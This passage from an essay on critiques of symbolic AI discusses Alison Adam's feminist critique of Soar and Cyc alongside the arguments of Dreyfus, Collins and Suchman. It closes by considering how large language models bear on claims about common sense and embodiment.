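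Polk and his co-authors also tried to match one person, picked at random from an experiment on syllogisms, which are arguments such as "No archers are bowlers, some bowlers are clowns, so some clowns are not archers". They assumed that this person wrongly took "all x are y" to mean that all y are x, failed to see that "no x are y" means that no y are x, and gave up when the premises came in an awkward form. They also adjusted the order in which Soar paid attention to things until the model fitted the person.

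This counts against the idea that Soar can only describe Carnegie undergraduates. The theory predicts that people will differ, for reasons that include how they interpret words, how careful they are and what they already know. But it treats many of these differences as errors. For example, it counts using outside knowledge as a mistake when the experimenter doesn't want it used, although doing so is often sensible outside the laboratory. Polk and colleagues also assume that "normal adults" already have the basic problem spaces. The phrase has the same function as Foley's "one of us" in the passages that Lorraine Code criticized.

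If researchers can match a new person by choosing three errors and adjusting an order of attention, it is hard to say what result would have counted against Soar. The psychologists Cooper and Shallice made a similar criticism in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995). They called Soar an impressive body of research, but found it "ill specified" as a psychological theory and said that it did not stand up to close testing as a unified theory. One of their worries was irrelevant specification. Programmers must fill in every detail before a program will run, including many on which the theory takes no position, so a match or mismatch may be due to a detail that nobody meant as a psychological claim.

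Cooper and Shallice's objection has nothing to do with gender, and it partly conflicts with Adam's. She suspects that Soar describes only some people, which requires its account of them to be definite. If Cooper and Shallice are right, that account may be too vague for a broader sample of subjects to help. Their criticism is more damaging to Newell's claim to have a theory of all human thinking. Unlike theirs, Adam's criticism explains why so few people thought to ask about the subjects.

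Suchman's explanation is that AI researchers took the fields they knew best as an adequate basis for imagining human beings in general. She sees the same habit in Soar and Cyc, and describes it as projecting a normal self that is unaware of being anyone in particular. But she also criticizes Adam for repeating a common misreading of her own book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Adam takes her to say that people act without plans, when her view is that planning is itself something people do in particular circumstances. Applied to Soar, this means that a student searching a problem space for an experimenter is really doing what Newell and Simon describe, but that it is a mistake to treat this activity as the hidden mechanism behind all others.

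### From a theory of the mind to a tool

Soar's aims changed before Adam's book came out. Suchman, citing Adam, says Newell's students qualified his ambitions and developed Soar into a programming language and a framework for building AI applications. York University's guide lists language processing and simulated air combat among Soar's uses.

Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes version 9.6, which still has production rules, impasses and chunking, and adds separate memories for facts and for past events, learning from rewards, and a system for reasoning about space and images. Laird presents it as an architecture for general, human-level AI, so Soar is still compared with people, but its programs no longer have to reproduce a particular student's detours.

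Who solved letter puzzles in Pittsburgh around 1960 matters much less when Soar is used as a tool. An engineer who wants a convincing simulated pilot can judge the program by how it flies. But the architecture doesn't include a pilot's knowledge, so someone has to supply the rules or the training and decide which pilots to learn from.

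## What do facts and rules leave out, and how does Adam's answer differ from Dreyfus's?

Cyc and Soar can use what people know only after someone has turned it into an assertion or an if-then rule. Soar also generates some knowledge itself, again as rules. In her discussion of p, the thing known, Adam argues that putting knowledge into these forms leaves out skill and bodily knowledge.

An engineer could enter facts and rules about bathing a baby, such as that wet babies are slippery and that an adult should support the baby's head. A parent also knows how firmly to hold a wriggling child and can tell a cry of hunger from a cry of tiredness, but may be unable to explain how. Adam and Furnival write that people gain much of their knowledge by having a body as well as a brain, and by growing up in a culture with similar people.

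### Is the loss gendered?

Pilots and bricklayers also know things they cannot put into words, so Adam needs a further reason to call leaving such knowledge out gendered. Part of that reason comes from Hilary Rose's argument about caring work, most of which women did. Her 1983 article "Hand, brain and heart" added caring to the manual and mental labour that Marxists had written about.

The other part is western philosophy's old habit of ranking one term in a pair above the other. Lorraine Code's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such pairs, including reason above emotion and mind above body. People have tended to link men with the higher term and women with the lower. Adam and Furnival give an example from law. If lawyers need rational minds, and people believe that men are naturally more rational, then men will seem better suited to the job.

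Adam's critics could reply that linking women's knowledge with the body repeats this stereotype and asks only that the lower term be valued more. Adam saw a similar danger when she wrote about how women talk. Keyes and Creel quote her warning that her model of women's speech was "a white, middle-class, Anglo-American English one", which probably did not fit New York Jewish speech.

Facts and rules leave out men's skills too. A bricklayer can feel when mortar is too wet, and a knowledge base can't capture that any more than it can capture how a parent holds a baby. Adam's criticism is therefore easier to defend as a claim about work and status than as one about how women think. According to York University's student guide, she contrasted chess, which Soar could handle, with working out how to cook a meal and also fetch the children from school. AI researchers treated chess as a test of intelligence,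 but hardly anyone treated the school run as one. If the criticism is about work and status, it also applies to a father who raises his children alone, and to the bricklayer, whose skill is overlooked because of class. Adam can accept both cases without giving up anything her argument needs.

### Dreyfus against Cyc

Lenat wanted Cyc to understand books and articles, and never expected it to bathe a baby. He thought that describing perception, emotion and movement in some detail would be enough. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a program could understand human activities from descriptions without any of the skills involved.

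Dreyfus had been criticizing symbolic AI since 1965, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who started from people's practical dealings with the world. By the third edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he thought this kind of AI had reached a dead end. Cyc was the awkward exception, and Lenat had given it a 60 per cent chance of success in a television programme that contrasted the two men's views. Dreyfus felt he had come across badly, so he used his new introduction to explain why he thought Cyc was doomed.

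Dreyfus's main claim is that common sense consists largely of skills for dealing with things and people. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the centre, but a grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum had argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that this is like saying that cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

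This shows only that experts need not be following rules, since how a skill feels is weak evidence about what produces it. Newell and Simon could reply that nobody had a rival explanation. Dreyfus admits that his first attempt at one, which involved holograms in the brain, was unconvincing. By 1992 he had a better candidate, neural networks, which learn from examples of situations and responses without being given rules.

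He then took an example from Lenat: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to mean the dog. If the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to mean the window. Lenat thought Cyc would need facts about dogs, windows and people to get this right. Dreyfus thought that readers imagine wanting the dog and know from experience how to get closer to something behind glass. If so, Cyc would need the feelings and bodily skills that Lenat had put aside to make his problem easier, even to understand a simple story.

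Even if Cyc had all the facts, it would have to classify the situation, search for facts that might bear on it, and work out which of them did. The more facts it had, the longer this would take, whereas a person who knows more about a subject usually finds it easier to recall what matters. Lenat admitted that searches slow down as a knowledge base grows, and proposed adding knowledge about where to look. Dreyfus objected that this would only add more facts to search through. That doesn't make it useless, since a library's catalogue also adds to what there is to read but still saves time. But Lenat did not yet have the knowledge he proposed to add. He planned to wait until his programs were finding distant analogies inefficiently, and then study how people narrow the search.

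Dreyfus's last example is giving presents. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a society in which giving back an identical object at once means refusing the gift. A return gift has to be different and come later, and people who grew up there can tell how different and how much later. They can also invent a new kind of gift that everyone recognizes as just right, so a program that read stories about them would have to understand gifts that broke its rules. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, also discussed a story in which Janet thinks of buying a kite for Jack, who already has one and will make her take it back. A four-year-old knows that Janet would take back the new kite, not the one Jack already has. An engineer might add a rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but the rule would be wrong for marbles and dollar bills, and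 a child can also have too many marbles.

Bourdieu explained the custom in a few sentences that people who had never lived in that society could follow. Dreyfus could reply that these readers understood because they had given presents themselves. Neither this example nor the others prove that Cyc had to fail, and Dreyfus concedes that nobody had shown the problems to be insoluble.

### Madeleine

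Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, also came up in the television debate. She used a wheelchair, had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, yet she had gained common sense from books read to her. Dreyfus recounts that her case was the answer to his claim that an intelligent being needs a body. The argument was that if Madeleine could learn about the world from sentences, perhaps Cyc could too.

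Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She was an expert at talking to people, had feelings, and had a body that had an inside and an outside and could move around in the world, so she could imagine what the people in her books were doing. He thought such skills and imagination might be necessary for getting common sense even from books.

Madeleine did without sight and the ordinary use of her hands, but she still had a body, so her case cannot show what would happen without one.

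The sociologist Harry Collins thought both sides had overlooked other people. In *Embedded or embodied?* (1996), a review of Dreyfus's book, he argued that Dreyfus wrongly attributes the characteristics of a group to each of its members. In *The New Orthodoxy* (2008), he accepted that human language depends on the kind of body humans have. If people had no legs, they would hardly talk about walking as they do. But he thought an individual could learn to speak the language fluently with very little of that body, perhaps only a brain, a larynx and ears, as long as they lived among people who speak it.

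Collins and his colleagues tested this with imitation games, in which judges question people and try to tell who really has a particular experience. Judges could not tell colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, from people who see colours. A sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists passed as one of them. Collins considers Madeleine looser support for the same view. These tests covered only talk, and Dreyfus thought that someone who could not tell one surgical cut from another did not understand surgery, however well they talked about it.

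Collins thought a machine would lack the social knowledge that people use when cycling in traffic. Engineers have built machines that balance on a bicycle, although riders can't explain how they balance. Riding in traffic is harder for a machine because it depends on local conventions, which differ between China and America. Collins thought people could learn these conventions only by growing up or living in a society, and that nobody knew how to give a machine the equivalent.

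His view affects Adam's argument about Cyc's team. If colour-blind people can learn to talk about colour, a man who has never looked after a child could learn to talk about childcare by spending years among people who do it. The team's composition would then matter less than whom its members had spent time with. Adam can accept this more easily than Dreyfus can, because she and Furnival mention growing up in a culture as well as having a body.

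### Does Adam need Dreyfus?

Adam and Dreyfus both trace symbolic AI to rationalist philosophy, in which knowing something means having the right representation of it in the mind. But Dreyfus asks whether a program built on that idea could ever be intelligent, while Adam asks whose knowledge it would contain and whose interests that would serve.

Adam's complaint that the traditional critics ignored race, class and gender applies to Dreyfus's account of giving presents. He writes that everyone's skills are coordinated, so that a situation normally prompts people to give a suitable gift. But in many families one person, often the mother, remembers the birthdays, chooses the presents and notices when someone will be offended. Dreyfus restores this skill to common sense but attributes it to everyone, much as Lenat attributed common-sense facts to everyone.

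Adam's publisher says that her critique "re-enforces many of the traditional criticisms" of AI. This is true of the half about p, what is known. Adam and Furnival cite Dreyfus and Adam's earlier papers for the claim that much knowledge is not propositional, but add no argument for it in their own paper. The half about S, the knower, does not depend on Dreyfus, because even if engineers could write down every skill, it would still matter whose skills they chose.

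Even in the half of her critique that concerns p, the proposition known, Adam has less to prove than Dreyfus. He has to show that the know-how missing from facts and rules is essential to intelligence, while she only has to show that it is missing and that people undervalue it.

Dreyfus's full argument would cause Adam some difficulty. If nobody's common sense can become facts and rules, then Cyc left out the professor's as completely as the waitress's, and it would be odd to complain that Cyc contained only the common sense of professional men. Adam can avoid the problem by saying that Cyc held what its builders would say about the world, but not the skills that they, like everyone else, used in living in it.

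### Building as well as criticizing

Adam also wanted to help build better systems, which she called "the more difficult task". *Shaping feminist artificial intelligence* (Toupin, 2023) begins the history of feminist AI with Adam and her graduate students. One of their projects was Furnival's sex discrimination adviser. They imagined people using it in public libraries, job centres and advice bureaux, because the Equal Opportunities Commission had only four regional offices in Britain.

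It gave the user a larger role than most expert systems did. Keyes and Creel note that legal expert systems of the time usually judged whether a case would succeed. This one offered past cases and left that judgement to the user. Adam and Furnival wanted to give her the confidence to call something sexual harassment when others called it harmless flirtation, without giving her false hope about going to court. They also drew on earlier work by Collins, who argued that users need some of an expert's background to interpret an expert system's advice. Since their users would know little about the law, the program was to offer limited help and then refer them to a human adviser.

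Adam admitted that her criticism also applied to her own alternatives. Pinto, in *Adam's view on AI and its specific problems*, quotes her describing them as "just as disembodied and unsituated" as traditional AI projects. The quotation comes from pages where Adam also discusses a second project, a language program based on how women repair misunderstandings in conversation, so it may not be about the adviser alone.

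The admission is a less serious problem for the adviser than it would be for Cyc. Lenat wanted Cyc to supply common sense itself, whereas the adviser left out that kind of knowledge and relied on its user to have it. She already knew her workplace, her manager and how a complaint might harm her, and could use that knowledge when she made her decision.

### What language models change

Language models have learned much of common sense by predicting text, without a body or hand-written rules about dogs or windows. They can correctly answer what Mary wanted and which kite would go back to the shop. Lenat was wrong to think that people would have to type in the basics first.

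Language models support Dreyfus's case against Cyc. They are neural networks, which he already considered more promising than symbols and rules. They also avoid Cyc's trouble with finding relevant facts, since a network of a given size does roughly the same amount of calculation for each word however many facts its training text contained. In 1992 he left open whether networks would work beyond a few special cases, and they have since done so.

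Dreyfus's suggestion that common sense requires a body holds up much less well. A language model is the example that Lenat's side wanted Madeleine to be, because it has learned from text without ever having a body. Dreyfus's defenders can answer, correctly, that people with bodies wrote the text, but they would then be conceding Collins's point that a speaker can get much of what it needs from other people's language. They could also limit Dreyfus's claim. Collins (2007), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, discusses the philosopher Evan Selinger's view that Dreyfus's argument applies only to symbolic AI and cannot show that later kinds of computer would need bodies. Collins had always read Dreyfus as making the wider claim, as many of Dreyfus's remarks suggest.

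There is some evidence that text leaves out part of what people know through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu, Peng, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant something is, how much people experience it by touch or smell, and how much it involves the hands or feet. The models' ratings matched people's most closely on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less closely on sensory features, and least closely on movement. Models also trained on images matched people's ratings more closely on visual features. The models are now several generations old, and rating a word is not the same as using a skill. Still, the results fit Adam and Dreyfus's expectation that sentences carry less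 of what people know through moving and touching.

Collins was right that a speaker needs little or no body, but he also predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers, unless it was embedded in social life. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen report that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which was told to act like a human, picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Collins wanted a harder test, such as editing a passage in which a word like "weerd" is misspelled on purpose, but current models can do that too. Either fluent conversation doesn't require social life, or learning from what millions of people wrote to each other is a way of being embedded in it. Collins seems to have meant more by embedding, since he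 expected such a machine to take part in a community that accepts or rejects new words its members propose.

Language models narrow the p half of Adam's argument. People write a great deal about looking after babies, so a model can give a new parent far more help than Cyc could, including advice on what different cries may mean. It still can't hold the baby, and it has learned only what carers managed to put into words. Its advice may also come mainly from carers who had time to write, and a robot body would not correct that.
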